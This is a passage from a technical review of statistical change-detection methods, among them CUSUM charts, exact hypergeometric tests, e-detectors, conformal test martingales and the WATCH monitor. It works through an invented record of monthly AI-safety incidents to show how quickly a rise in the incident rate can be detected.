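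Smoothing is meant to fill in values missing from the baseline, but for counts it would produce impossible values, such as 0.3 incidents in a month. Chatterjee and Qiu point out that plain resampling fails if no baseline value exceeds the constant that the CUSUM subtracts at each step, because the simulated sum never rises. This would happen to a developer whose baseline contained no incidents. If incidents average one every six months, an 18-month baseline has about a 5% chance of containing none.

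The method has to assume that the baseline period was stable, though a developer can at least check it for obvious changes. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* offers exact distribution-free charts for this check when the baseline consists of single observations. Lombard and Hawkins also complain that users must recalculate bootstrap limits after every permanent shift in the process, whereas the limits of a rank chart never change.

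A parametric bootstrap needs less data. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* shows that it is exact with any number of baseline events when the gaps are exponential and the CUSUM is designed to detect a fixed multiple of the estimated average gap. Multiplying all the gaps by the same number doesn't change the calculation, so the result doesn't depend on the unknown rate. The developer would again be assuming that the gaps are exponential, but would no longer have to treat a baseline estimated from three gaps as exact.

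### Yes-or-no data leave no distribution to get wrong

Counts can follow many distributions, but an observation recorded as 1 when an incident occurs and 0 otherwise must follow a Bernoulli distribution. If the observations are independent and the probability of a 1 stays constant, the only unknown is the rate.

This is true even if some conversations are much riskier than others. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand, at random, involves an agent with access to customers' email. Each conversation's outcome is still a single toss of a coin weighted by the average risk. This model can fail if one jailbreak leads to many incidents, because the outcomes are then not independent, or if risky conversations become more common, because the average risk then changes. A distribution-free method has the same weaknesses. So dropping the model gains nothing for yes-or-no data, and the developer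 instead needs a method that works without knowing the baseline rate.

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) uses Fisher's exact test to monitor for a change without knowing the normal rate. The conditional vaccine test removes an unknown Poisson rate in much the same way.

Suppose there are $t$ observations, $s$ of which are ones, and the analyst splits the record after observation $k$. If the rate is always $\theta$, any particular sequence with $s$ ones has probability $\theta^s(1-\theta)^{t-s}$, wherever the ones fall. The number of sequences with $a$ ones before the split and $s-a$ after it is $\binom{k}{a}\binom{t-k}{s-a}$, and the number with $s$ ones anywhere is $\binom{t}{s}$. The probability of $a$ ones before the split, given $s$ in total, is therefore

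$$\frac{\binom{k}{a}\binom{t-k}{s-a}\,\theta^s(1-\theta)^{t-s}}{\binom{t}{s}\,\theta^s(1-\theta)^{t-s}} = \frac{\binom{k}{a}\binom{t-k}{s-a}}{\binom{t}{s}}.$$

The unknown rate cancels, leaving the *hypergeometric* distribution, which also gives the chance of drawing $a$ red balls in $k$ draws without replacement from an urn of $t$ balls, $s$ of which are red. To test for an increase, the analyst sums the probabilities of $a$ or fewer ones before the split.

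In the invented record, 7 of the 24 months had an incident, 3 of them in the first 18 months. The chance of 3 or fewer there is

$$\frac{\binom{6}{4}\binom{18}{3}+\binom{6}{5}\binom{18}{2}+\binom{6}{6}\binom{18}{1}}{\binom{24}{7}} = \frac{13{,}176}{346{,}104} = 0.038.$$

Each time an observation arrives, an online monitor repeats this test for every possible split and keeps the smallest p-value. For the invented record, the smallest p-value is 0.21 in month 19, 0.13 in month 21, 0.089 in month 23 and 0.038 in month 24. In each of these months, it comes from the split after month 18, where the change occurred.

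The alarm threshold has to allow for all this searching. Ross and colleagues want the chance of a false alarm at each step, given none so far, to be a constant $\alpha$, which makes the average run length $1/\alpha$. They find the thresholds by simulating a million sequences of 2,000 observations each. At the first step they choose the threshold that a fraction $\alpha$ of the sequences cross, then discard those sequences and repeat the process with the rest at the next step. For an average run length of 500 months, the chance of a false alarm each month, given none so far, must be 1 in 500, so a smallest p-value of 0.038 is far too large to raise an alarm.

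The right thresholds depend on how many ones have occurred so far, and there are too many possible sequences to prepare a table for each. Ross and colleagues therefore simulate only a rate of 0.5, where false alarms are most frequent, and use those thresholds for every rate. They also smooth the results across neighbouring splits. With few events, the p-value can take only a few values, so without smoothing the monitor might miss its target run length by a wide margin.

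### How well the exact test performs

Ross and colleagues compared their test with an ideal CUSUM that knew the rates both before and after the change. Each delay below is an average over 20,000 simulated sequences, with the target run length set to 500 observations and the lighter of the two smoothing constants that they tried left out:

| Change in rate | Stable observations before the change | Delay of the ideal CUSUM | Delay of the exact test |
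|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 50 | 43.7 | 163.2 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 300 | 43.9 | 55.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 50 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 300 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

With 300 earlier observations, containing 30 events on average, not knowing the normal rate lengthens the delay in detecting a doubling by about a quarter. With 50 observations and five events, the delay nearly quadruples, to 163 observations, during which about 33 more events occur. A fivefold rise is much easier to detect, and even after a short baseline the exact test is only about three observations slower than the ideal CUSUM.

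Ross and colleagues point out that nobody has the information the ideal CUSUM uses, so they also tested a CUSUM with both rates set 0.1 too high. When the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.2 after 50 observations, this CUSUM took 497.0 observations to raise an alarm. They conclude that the exact test is better when the rates are uncertain.

However, the two monitors did not have equal false-alarm rates. The misspecified CUSUM was designed to detect a rise from 0.2 to 0.3, with a threshold that gave about 500 observations between false alarms at a normal rate of 0.2. The 497 observations it took to signal after the real rate rose to 0.2 were therefore just its planned time to a false alarm. At the true baseline of 0.1, by a rough calculation, it would give a false alarm about once in 100,000 observations, compared with once in 589 for the exact test.

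A fairer comparison keeps the misspecified scores but lowers the threshold. Slightly rounded, those scores add 0.75 to the sum for each event and subtract 0.25 for each observation without one. With the threshold at 2.25, the average run length at a rate of 0.1 is 515 observations. After a rise to 0.2, this CUSUM takes about 61 observations to raise an alarm, starting from a sum of zero. That is slower than the ideal CUSUM but much faster than the exact test, which takes 163.

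So nearly all the harm came from a threshold set for the wrong baseline, and little came from the wrong scores. The developer can't lower the threshold correctly without knowing the baseline, which is the reason to use the exact test.

The simulations provide less evidence about very rare events. Ross and colleagues measured detection delays only for starting rates of 0.1 and above. At a rate of 0.01, they report only the average run length before a false alarm, which was 971 observations instead of the intended 500. False alarms are therefore rarer than intended, but the monitor requires stronger evidence than necessary and presumably detects real changes later. A rate of one incident in 60 million conversations is far below any rate they tested.

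A developer can bring the incident rate back into the tested range by treating each month as one observation. With Poisson counts, the share of months with an incident is 15% at the invented baseline and 57% after the fivefold rise. The closest simulated changes, from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 0.2 to 0.6, took about 11 and 14 observations to detect after 50 stable ones. A delay of around a year would be respectable for a monitor that starts without an estimate of the normal rate. But it requires about four years of stable history, and the invented record covers only 18 months.

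When the monitor counts months with incidents, several incidents from one jailbreak add only one to the count if they fall in the same month, so a short cluster doesn't inflate it. However, a month with ten unrelated incidents also counts only once. To keep growing use from looking like growing risk, the developer could replace months with blocks of equal numbers of conversations.

After an alarm, Ross and colleagues restart the test and discard all earlier observations. This is a minor loss in a data stream with thousands of events, but one false alarm would make the developer discard years of data.

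### Newer charts for gaps

Recent work has moved towards monitoring both how often events happen and how bad they are. *Non-Parametric Time Between Events and Amplitude Methods for Monitoring Drought Characteristics* (Scagliarini, 2025) takes the severity of each drought month in Bologna and the time since the previous one, scales both by their baseline averages, and divides severity by time. This ratio rises if droughts become more frequent or more severe. After each event, the method repeats a rank-based search for a change, using either the Mann-Whitney or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, with thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm constant. A developer could do the same with incidents if their severity ratings were reliable.

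The baseline ran from 1946 to 1989 and contained 47 drought months. Both versions then found a worsening from August 2003. In simulations with a similar baseline, the false-alarm rate per event was 0.22% for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov version and 0.18% for the Mann-Whitney version, below the intended 0.27%. Both versions took about nine observations to detect a one-standard-deviation fall in the underlying climate index, which makes drought months more severe and about four times as common.

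Those simulations drew each month independently, but real drought months are not independent. Each value of the index covers 12 months of weather, so consecutive values share 11 of them. In the baseline, the average gap between drought months was 10.9 months but the median was only 1, because droughts came in runs. If the months had been independent, the median would have been about seven. The false-alarm rates therefore apply to events that don't cluster, and a developer whose incidents do cluster should not rely on them.

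Newer parametric gap charts still need a large baseline. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) studies the Weibull distribution, which extends the exponential by letting the chance of an event change with the time since the last one. For one choice of parameters, with 30 baseline gaps, the average run length had a mean of 340 and a standard deviation of 136 across baseline samples. The standard deviation fell below a tenth of the mean only with about 800 gaps, which the developer would need 400 years to collect at its baseline rate.

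*A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning* (2023) checks every possible new rate at once, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the size of the change, but its test for yes-or-no data assumes the old rate is known. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) gives a method, related to e-detectors, that works when both the old and new distributions are unknown.

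*Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) extends a CUSUM for unknown pre-change and post-change distributions from independent data to *Markov* data, in which each observation may depend on the one before. It estimates the pre-change distribution from past observations and the post-change distribution with a general-purpose data-compression code. This method could in principle describe a jailbreak that makes an incident more likely in the month after another incident. But the developer would have to learn how one month affects the next as well as the normal rate, and the first 18 months of the invented record contain no two consecutive months with incidents.

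## Can false alarms be bounded without a model?

Ross and colleagues simulated a million sequences to set the alarm thresholds of their exact test. Another family of monitors needs no simulation. These monitors measure evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the rate has risen, and a developer who wants an average run length of at least 200 months sets the threshold at 200.

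### Bets that seldom pay when nothing has changed

The gambler starts with one dollar, and each month's bet multiplies the gambler's money by a number $L_t$ that depends on what happened. This number is never negative, and if nothing has changed, its expected value given everything that happened before is at most 1. The bets are then at best fair, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds one dollar, whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop.

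*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $c$ dollars, and let $P$ be the probability of ever getting there. The expected money at the end is at least $cP$, and it can't exceed one dollar, so $P \le 1/c$. The chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is therefore at most 5%, even if the gambler bets forever and checks the result every month. Repeating a standard 5% test every month doesn't limit the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%.

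For yes-or-no data, the bet needs a stated upper bound $p_0$ on the baseline probability and a higher probability $q$ to bet on:

$$L_t = \frac{q}{p_0}\ \text{ after an incident}, \qquad L_t = \frac{1-q}{1-p_0}\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

For the invented two-year record, let $p_0 = 1/6$ be the highest acceptable chance of an incident in a month, and let $q = 1/2$. The gambler's money is multiplied by 3 in a month with an incident and by 0.6 in a month without one. If the chance of an incident is exactly $p_0$, the average multiplier is $\tfrac16 \times 3 + \tfrac56 \times 0.6 = 1$. If the chance is lower, the average is less than 1.

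Seven of the 24 months had an incident, so a gambler who began in month 1 would have $3^7 \times 0.6^{17}$ dollars, or 37 cents, at the end. One who began in month 19, when the rate rose, would have 29 dollars. The early gambler lost so much during the quiet months that the later winnings could not make up the loss.

### E-detectors

Nobody knows in advance that month 19 is the time to start. Shin and colleagues solve this by giving the gambler a new dollar to bet every month. Their *e-detector* tracks the resulting bets in one of two ways:

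$$M^{\text{SR}}_t = L_t\,(M^{\text{SR}}_{t-1} + 1), \qquad M^{\text{CU}}_t = L_t \max(M^{\text{CU}}_{t-1},\, 1),$$

with both starting at zero. The first adds up the money from every starting month, like the classical Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which Wang and Xie describe as a sum over possible change points where the CUSUM takes the maximum. The second keeps only the most successful bet, as a CUSUM does.

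In month 1, which had no incident, the Shiryaev-Roberts total is $0.6 \times (0+1) = 0.6$. In month 2 it is $0.6 \times 1.6 = 0.96$, and the incident in month 3 raises it to $3 \times 1.96 = 5.88$. Here is the end of the record:

| Month | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Multiplier | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
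| CUSUM type | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 29.2 |
| Shiryaev-Roberts type | 2.6 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 48.7 | 149.2 |

The proof that the threshold sets the average run length takes a few lines. By the time $\tau$ at which the gambler stops, $\tau$ dollars have gone into the game. No bet is better than fair, so the expected total satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau],$$

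which is the definition of an e-detector. If the monitor raises its alarm when the total reaches $1/\alpha$, then $M_\tau \ge 1/\alpha$ at the alarm, and so $\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ge 1/\alpha$.

With a threshold of 100, the Shiryaev-Roberts version raises an alarm in month 24 and the CUSUM version does not. Shiryaev-Roberts uses a sum and CUSUM uses only the largest term in it, so CUSUM can't raise an alarm first at the same threshold. A lower threshold would also be valid for CUSUM, but finding one requires good knowledge of the data before the change, and Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when that knowledge is missing. The guarantee for the sum is also fairly tight. If each month independently has exactly a 1/6 chance of an incident, the average run length equals the average total at the alarm. That total is between 100 and 303, because it was below 100 a month earlier and could at most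 triple after the new dollar was added.

The limit on early false alarms that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved for their own procedures also holds for e-detectors. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that a similar limit holds even if the analyst uses the data to decide when to stop monitoring. With threshold $b$, the chance of a false alarm by the time monitoring stops is at most the expected stopping time divided by $b$. He also proves the converse, that any alarm rule with this property can be written as an e-detector.

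### Counting incidents without assuming Poisson

Yes-or-no data ignore the second incident in month 21. For bounded data scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a mean of at most $m$, Shin and colleagues use the multiplier

$$L_t = 1 + \lambda\left(\frac{x_t}{m} - 1\right), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the money at stake. The average multiplier is at most 1 whenever the mean is at most $m$, whatever the shape of the distribution. Incident counts don't even need an upper limit for this bet, because a count is never negative and the multiplier therefore never falls below $1-\lambda$.

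With $m = 1/6$ incident per month and $\lambda = 0.4$, the multiplier is 0.6 for a month with no incident, 3 for one incident and 5.4 for two. Only month 21 differs from the table, and the Shiryaev-Roberts total in month 24 becomes 255. A threshold of 205 would therefore give an alarm in month 24, the same month as the crude CUSUM with an average run length of 205 months. The CUSUM's average run length depended on the Poisson model and fell to 64 months when incidents came in pairs, while the e-detector's stays at 205 months or more in both cases.

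In this example, dropping the Poisson model does not delay detection. But both monitors use the baseline, and the e-detector also needs an assumption about dependence, namely that each month's expected count, *given everything that happened before*, is at most 1/6. The distribution may vary from month to month within that limit. If a jailbreak keeps working into the next month, it pushes the expected count above the limit, and the false-alarm guarantee no longer applies.

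Changing exposure is easier to handle. The developer can multiply a stated rate per conversation by the number of conversations in each month to get that month's $m$. Ramdas also describes a version in which the allowance for false alarms grows with accumulated exposure instead of calendar time. A developer could then require an average of at least a billion conversations before a false alarm.

The size of the bet still matters. After a fivefold rise with Poisson counts, a stake of $\lambda = 0.4$ typically grows the gambler's money by about 72% a month, measured by the average logarithm of the multiplier. After a doubling, the same stake typically shrinks the money by about 3% a month, while a stake of 0.15 grows it by 6%. Since an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, the gambler can split each new dollar between the two bets and keep the guarantee. For the invented record, the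 combined total is 200 in month 24, just short of the 205 needed for an alarm, so splitting the money would have delayed the alarm by at least a month.

### Delays in theory and on the basketball court

For a single bet of this kind, Shin and colleagues prove that the worst-case average delay is at most

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D} + \frac{V}{D^2} + 1,$$

where $D$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of $\log L_t$ after the change, and the observations after the change are independent draws from one distribution. For the fivefold rise, with $\lambda = 0.4$ and a threshold of 205, the formula gives 14 months. The actual average should be shorter, since the bound counts only money staked after the change, while the monitor usually has some winnings left from earlier bets. If the bet suits the change, the first term grows at the same rate as the theoretical lower limit on delay when false alarms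 become very rare.

They monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved after LeBron James returned in 2014. They tracked the team's winning margins, and also its wins and losses from the 2010–11 season onward. For the wins and losses, they stated that the chance of winning was at most 49% before any improvement, and looked for a rise to 51% or more. With a threshold of 1,000 games, longer than 12 regular seasons, a mixture of 69 bets raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season. On the winning margins, the Shiryaev-Roberts version raised the alarm on 10 March 2015, and the CUSUM version only on 6 February 2016.

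They also simulated yes-or-no data in which the probability of an event rose from 50% to 60%, with a target run length of 500 observations. An ideal CUSUM that knew both probabilities had a worst average delay of 91 observations. The Shiryaev-Roberts e-detector used its ready-made threshold and did not know the new probability, yet it was often as fast as the CUSUM and was faster when the change came late. This is impressive, but the e-detector knew the old rate exactly, and events occurred in about half the observations, which is far more frequent than one incident every six months.

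### The price is a stated baseline

The developer with four incidents in two years could use either end of the 95% interval (1.1 or 10.2 expected incidents) as the stated bound, and the results would be very different.

If the developer states a baseline of 1.1 when the true value is 4, the guarantee fails. A single incident then multiplies the gambler's money by 9.3 instead of 3, and the bets are better than fair even though nothing has changed. With Poisson counts and a threshold of 205, a rough calculation gives an average run length of only about 30 months.

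If the developer states a bound of 10.2, the guarantee holds, but an incident multiplies the money by only 1.5. The total for the invented record reaches 20 by month 24, well short of 205. After the fivefold rise, the stake typically grows by 15% a month instead of 72%, so one dollar takes about 38 months to become 205 dollars, compared with 10 months under the correct bound. A doubling of the true rate would still be below the stated bound, so the monitor would treat it as normal.

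A developer who worries mainly about false alarms is safer stating a bound that is too high. But the drawback of doing so is greatest when the record is short, because the plausible baselines are then furthest apart.

### Betting against every baseline at once

A better method would state no baseline and assume only that the observations are exchangeable. For yes-or-no data, no single bet on the raw outcomes works under that assumption alone, because the bet would have to be fair or unfavorable to the gambler for every constant probability of an incident. When that probability is close to 1, an incident is nearly certain, so the multiplier for an incident can't exceed 1. When it is close to 0, a month without an incident is nearly certain, so the multiplier for such a month can't exceed 1 either, and the gambler can never gain money.

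*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves this in general and then gives a method that avoids the limitation. A gambler plays a separate game against each possible probability, and the evidence against "no change" is the money in the game where the gambler has the least. That amount can grow because different games may have the least money at different times. No method can detect every departure from exchangeability, so this one targets sequences in which each outcome depends on the one before. On incident data, it therefore tests for clustering more than for a higher rate.

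Saha and Ramdas apply the same idea to change points. For each candidate baseline $\theta$, their monitor starts a new bet every month and adds up the money from all the bets. It raises an alarm only when every candidate's total reaches the threshold, so the guarantee on average run length holds whichever candidate is true. In one version for bounded data, the monitor spreads the money over all possible new rates instead of choosing one.

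This version is easy to compute for months with and without an incident. The monitor's evidence is the gambler's lowest total over all candidate baselines. In month 24 of the invented record, the candidate with a constant 35% chance of an incident leaves the gambler with about 13 dollars after paying in 24, because a moderately high baseline explains the whole record well. The monitor's evidence is therefore at most 13, while the version with a stated bound of 1/6 had reached 149.

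Saha and Ramdas prove that the method detects a change about as fast as possible when the threshold is large and the change comes late enough. An early change leaves little baseline data for comparison, and the method can't distinguish a change at the very start from a different constant baseline. They also extend the method to yes-or-no data in which each outcome depends on the previous one. This could describe some clustering, but the method then needs evidence against every plausible pattern of clustering too.

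### Conformal test martingales

*Conformal test martingales* avoid the baseline by hiding the raw outcomes from the gambler, who sees only how strange each new observation looks beside the earlier ones. The method has four steps:

1. Give every observation a strangeness score. For monthly incidents, the score can be the count itself.
2. Compute the *conformal p-value* of the newest observation,

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i: s_i > s_n\} + u_n\,\#\{i: s_i = s_n\}}{n},$$

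   where $s_i$ is the score of observation $i$, and $u_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
3. Multiply the gambler's money by $h(p_n)$, where the *betting function* $h$ is never negative and has an average of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The gambler must choose it before seeing $p_n$.
4. Raise an alarm when the money reaches a threshold $c$.

If the observations are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. Every bet is then fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to $1/c$. If the developer prefers to control the average run length, the gambler can start a new bet every month, as in an e-detector.

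A common betting function is $h(p) = \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, which pays well when p-values are small. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes software that offers this bet and mixtures of it over several values of $\varepsilon$. A single small p-value may reflect a passing anomaly, while a sustained run of them makes the money grow and suggests a lasting change.

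When most counts are zero, the gambler has little to bet on. Until the first incident, all months tie, and the p-value is the random number $u_n$. By month 20 of the invented record, four months have had an incident, so a zero can produce any p-value from 0.2 to 1, which is hard to tell apart from $u_n$ alone. The single incident in month 19 could produce any p-value from 0 to 0.21.

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and every $u_n$ set to one half, a gambler who knew to start in month 19 would turn one dollar into about 3 dollars by month 24. The bet on counts with a stated baseline of 1/6 would have turned it into 52 dollars. The result also depends heavily on chance, as it does when an analyst jitters the counts. In month 21, which had the highest count up to that point, the multiplier is about 10 if $u_n = 0.05$ and about 2.4 if $u_n = 0.95$.

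Theory gives only limited assurance that these methods detect changes quickly. *Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (2021) simulated yes-or-no data in which the probability changes once. Existing conformal martingales worked well in simple cases but could be made much more efficient. *Conformal testing* (2021) designed new ones for data in which each outcome depends on the last, and their results were similar to those of the worst-game method of Ramdas and colleagues. According to *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024), theoretical results on efficiency existed only for toy yes-or-no problems. For yes-or-no data, *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) proves a limit on how far one conformal martingale can fall behind a gambler who knows the probabilities before and after the change, but describes the result as preliminary.

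### WATCH and deployed AI

Conformal martingales are much more useful when every use of a system produces a distinct score. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to monitor deployed machine-learning models. For a model that predicts a number, the strangeness score is the size of its error. For an image classifier, it is one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label.

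An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any change in the data, including harmless ones. If a hospital begins to see more young patients, whose risks are easier to predict, the observations are no longer exchangeable, even though the model is not failing. Alongside its main martingale, WATCH runs a second one that monitors only the model's inputs. When the second martingale detects a shift, WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and reweights the old data to match. The main martingale then tests whether the errors are unusual for the new mix of inputs. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. If both raise alarms, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to help.

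Prinster and colleagues tested this on three tables of data, covering medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, each with between 17,000 and 33,000 entries. They introduced harmful changes artificially and compared WATCH with an earlier method that tracks how often a model's prediction intervals miss the truth. These are average delays, in predictions, over 200 runs with the reweighted intervals:

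| False-alarm standard | Method | Medical spending | Bicycle rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm | WATCH | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| | Tracking missed intervals | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| Average run length of 20,000 | WATCH | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| | Tracking missed intervals | 111 | 154 | 193 |

WATCH detects harmful changes at least three times as fast under the stricter standard. Under the looser standard, its advantage is small for medical spending and disappears for bicycle rentals. An ordinary conformal martingale detects these changes about as quickly as WATCH, so the main benefit of the reweighting is fewer unnecessary alarms. On two sets of artificially corrupted images, WATCH raised roughly a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale, but it missed slightly more harmful changes when the corruption was mild.

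The false-alarm guarantee is weaker than early versions of the paper stated. A review with the AI model Claude Opus 5 led to the discovery of a gap in the main theorem, which a later revision corrects. The original theorem allowed the order of past observations to affect the next one. In a three-observation counterexample, the p-values look correct individually but are not independent, and a bet that should be fair can gain 8.3% on average. The revision's new condition excludes such cases, and the type of shift used in the experiments satisfies it.

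A second gap arises in practice because WATCH, once it starts adapting, compares every new observation with the same fixed set of old ones, which makes the p-values depend on one another. The guarantee is then exact only if that set represents the old distribution perfectly, or if the analyst collects a new set for each comparison. Hennhöfer and colleagues give a similar warning about their own software and call the curves they plot from a fixed comparison set illustrative.

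WATCH monitors inputs and prediction errors, not rare incidents. Its delays of 100 to 200 predictions are short only because each prediction is informative. A chat service would get similarly plentiful data by scoring every conversation for harmfulness, but these scores could not replace its incident record. Prinster and colleagues leave general-purpose AI models and agents to future work.

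## How many events must happen before any method can notice a change?

A month of incident counts carries much less information than a stream of prediction errors. A theorem shows that, to first order, the detection delay is at least the logarithm of the average run length (the mean time between false alarms) divided by the information each period carries about the change. For a service with one incident a month and a false alarm every ten years, the bound is about 25 incidents after the rate doubles. With so few incidents, though, the first-order approximation can be badly off.

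### The information limit

The information in one period is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_1\!\left[\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\right].$$

For monitors with an average run length of at least $\gamma$, the theorem is

$$\text{delay} \;\ge\; \frac{\log\gamma}{D}\,(1+o(1)) \quad\text{as } \gamma\to\infty,$$

where $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ grows. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), Lorden proved a version for the worst possible history before the change, and Lai later proved one for the average delay.

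Wang and Xie show why the CUSUM reaches this limit. When nothing has changed, each time the sum climbs from zero, it has at most an $e^{-b}$ chance of reaching the threshold $b$ before it falls back. The average run length is therefore at least $e^b$, so setting $b = \log\gamma$ makes it at least $\gamma$. After a change, the sum rises by $D$ per period on average, so it reaches $\log\gamma$ after about $\log\gamma/D$ periods.

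For Poisson counts, the log-likelihood ratio of a month with $x$ incidents is $x\log(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)$. After the change, $x$ averages $\lambda_1$, so

$$D = \lambda_1\log\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0).$$

Suppose a service has one incident a month and the developer accepts a false alarm every 120 months. A doubling then carries $2\log 2-1=0.386$ units of information a month. Since $\log 120=4.79$, the formula gives a delay of 12.4 months, during which about 25 incidents occur. Here are the results for other increases, next to those of a CUSUM that checks the counts once a month:

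| Rise in the rate | Information per month | Months, by the formula | Events, by the formula | Events, CUSUM of monthly counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.108 | 44 | 66 | about 25 |
| Doubling | 0.386 | 12.4 | 25 | 15 |
| Tripling | 1.30 | 3.7 | 11 | 10 |
| Fivefold | 4.05 | 1.2 | 6 | 8 |
| Tenfold | 14.0 | 0.3 | 3 or 4 | 10 |

The CUSUMs use slightly rounded likelihood-ratio scores. Their average run lengths range from 120 to 273 months because whole-number counts don't allow an exact match. To detect the doubling, the CUSUM adds each month's count minus 1.5 and raises an alarm at 4. Its average run length is 122 months and its average delay is 7.5 months.

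That delay is well below the supposed limit. The theorem applies to very long run lengths, and 120 months is not long compared with the 44-month delay the formula gives for a 50% rise. The earlier example of a fivefold rise from one incident every six months shows the error more clearly. For CUSUMs with run lengths of 66, 205 and about 1,360 months, the formula gives delays of 6.2, 7.9 and 10.7 months, while the true averages were 4.2, 5.7 and 8.6. The formula is about two months too high each time, but it correctly predicts how much a longer run length adds to the delay.

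For large increases, the formula instead gives too low a number, because an analyst who counts by month can't raise an alarm before the month ends. After a tenfold rise, ten incidents will usually have happened by then. Checking every day would bring the number closer to the formula's three or four.

Moustakides proved that the likelihood-ratio CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay when both rates are known, so the last column is close to the minimum for monthly counts. At this false-alarm rate, no method will reliably detect a doubling after five incidents.

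### Rare events take longer, not more events

In the formula, the number of events needed after the rate rises by a factor of $R$ is

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{\log R-1+1/R}.$$

The number of incidents needed to detect a given proportional increase does not depend on the baseline rate. Detecting a doubling takes about 25 incidents, whether a service normally has 100 a month or two a year. After the doubling, the first service collects them in under four days and the second in 74 months.

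The comparison is fairest if the number of baseline incidents between false alarms is the same for both services. At one incident every six months, 120 baseline incidents take 60 years, and the CUSUM for a doubling takes about 45 months to detect it instead of 7.5. A developer who instead allows one false alarm every ten years is accepting one for every 20 baseline incidents. By a rough calculation, the best delay is then about 20 months, or seven incidents, but it is shorter only because more false alarms are allowed per incident.

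Detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about six months to the detection of a doubling from one incident a month. The size of the change matters far more, since halving a small proportional increase roughly quadruples the number of events the formula requires.

All these numbers refer to independent events. If incidents always come in pairs with a common cause, the developer needs 25 pairs, or 50 incidents, to learn as much as from 25 independent incidents.

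### What the limit leaves out

The limit assumes that the analyst knows the distribution before the change. Dropping the Poisson model while keeping a stated baseline requires fairly few extra events. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves a limit for bounded data when the analyst states only the highest mean possible before the change. The information in this second limit is the smallest divergence between the new distribution and *any* distribution that satisfies the stated bound. It equals the fastest average growth a gambler can achieve with the kind of bet Shin and colleagues use, and an e-detector can reach this limit.

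If the counts are Poisson and the rate doubles from one a month, this information is about 0.315 instead of 0.386. The formula's delay rises from 12 months to 15, and the number of incidents from 25 to 30. For the fivefold rise from one incident every six months, dropping the Poisson assumption also lengthens the delay by about a fifth. The longer delay seems reasonable in exchange for protection against assuming the wrong distribution.

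Learning the baseline can cost much more, as Ross and colleagues' nearly fourfold delay after a short history showed. Sometimes the data are too few for any method. Saha and Ramdas consider monitors that limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to $\alpha$, whatever the constant baseline. If a change comes after $T$ periods, they prove that the chance of ever detecting it is at most

$$\frac{T\,D_0+\log 2}{\log(1/\alpha)},$$

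where $D_0$ is the information that each period *before* the change carries against the new rate. Suppose the rate doubles after 18 months at one incident every six months. With $\alpha=5\%$, even a monitor that correctly assumes Poisson counts has at most a 54% chance of ever noticing. With $\alpha=1\%$, the maximum is 35%. Waiting longer after the change doesn't help, because the early record contains too little evidence that the rate was ever lower. For a fivefold rise, the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out.

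Their simulations show that a long history does not entirely remove the extra delay in detection. When the mean of normally distributed data shifted by one standard deviation after 500 stable observations, their monitor took 17.3 observations on average to detect the change, while the formula predicted 13.8. In yes-or-no data where the probability of a yes rose from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations, a conservative version of the monitor had a median delay of 314 observations, while the formula predicted 132. Allowing for the finite history raised the prediction to 245, so the finite history accounts for much of the difference, but not all.

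The new rate is usually unknown as well. *Sequential change-point detection via online convex optimization* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2017) studies monitors that score each new observation using an estimate of that rate from earlier observations only. Estimation errors add a term to the paper's upper bound on detection delay. This term becomes small relative to the main term as false alarms become rarer, but it may not be small with only a handful of incidents.

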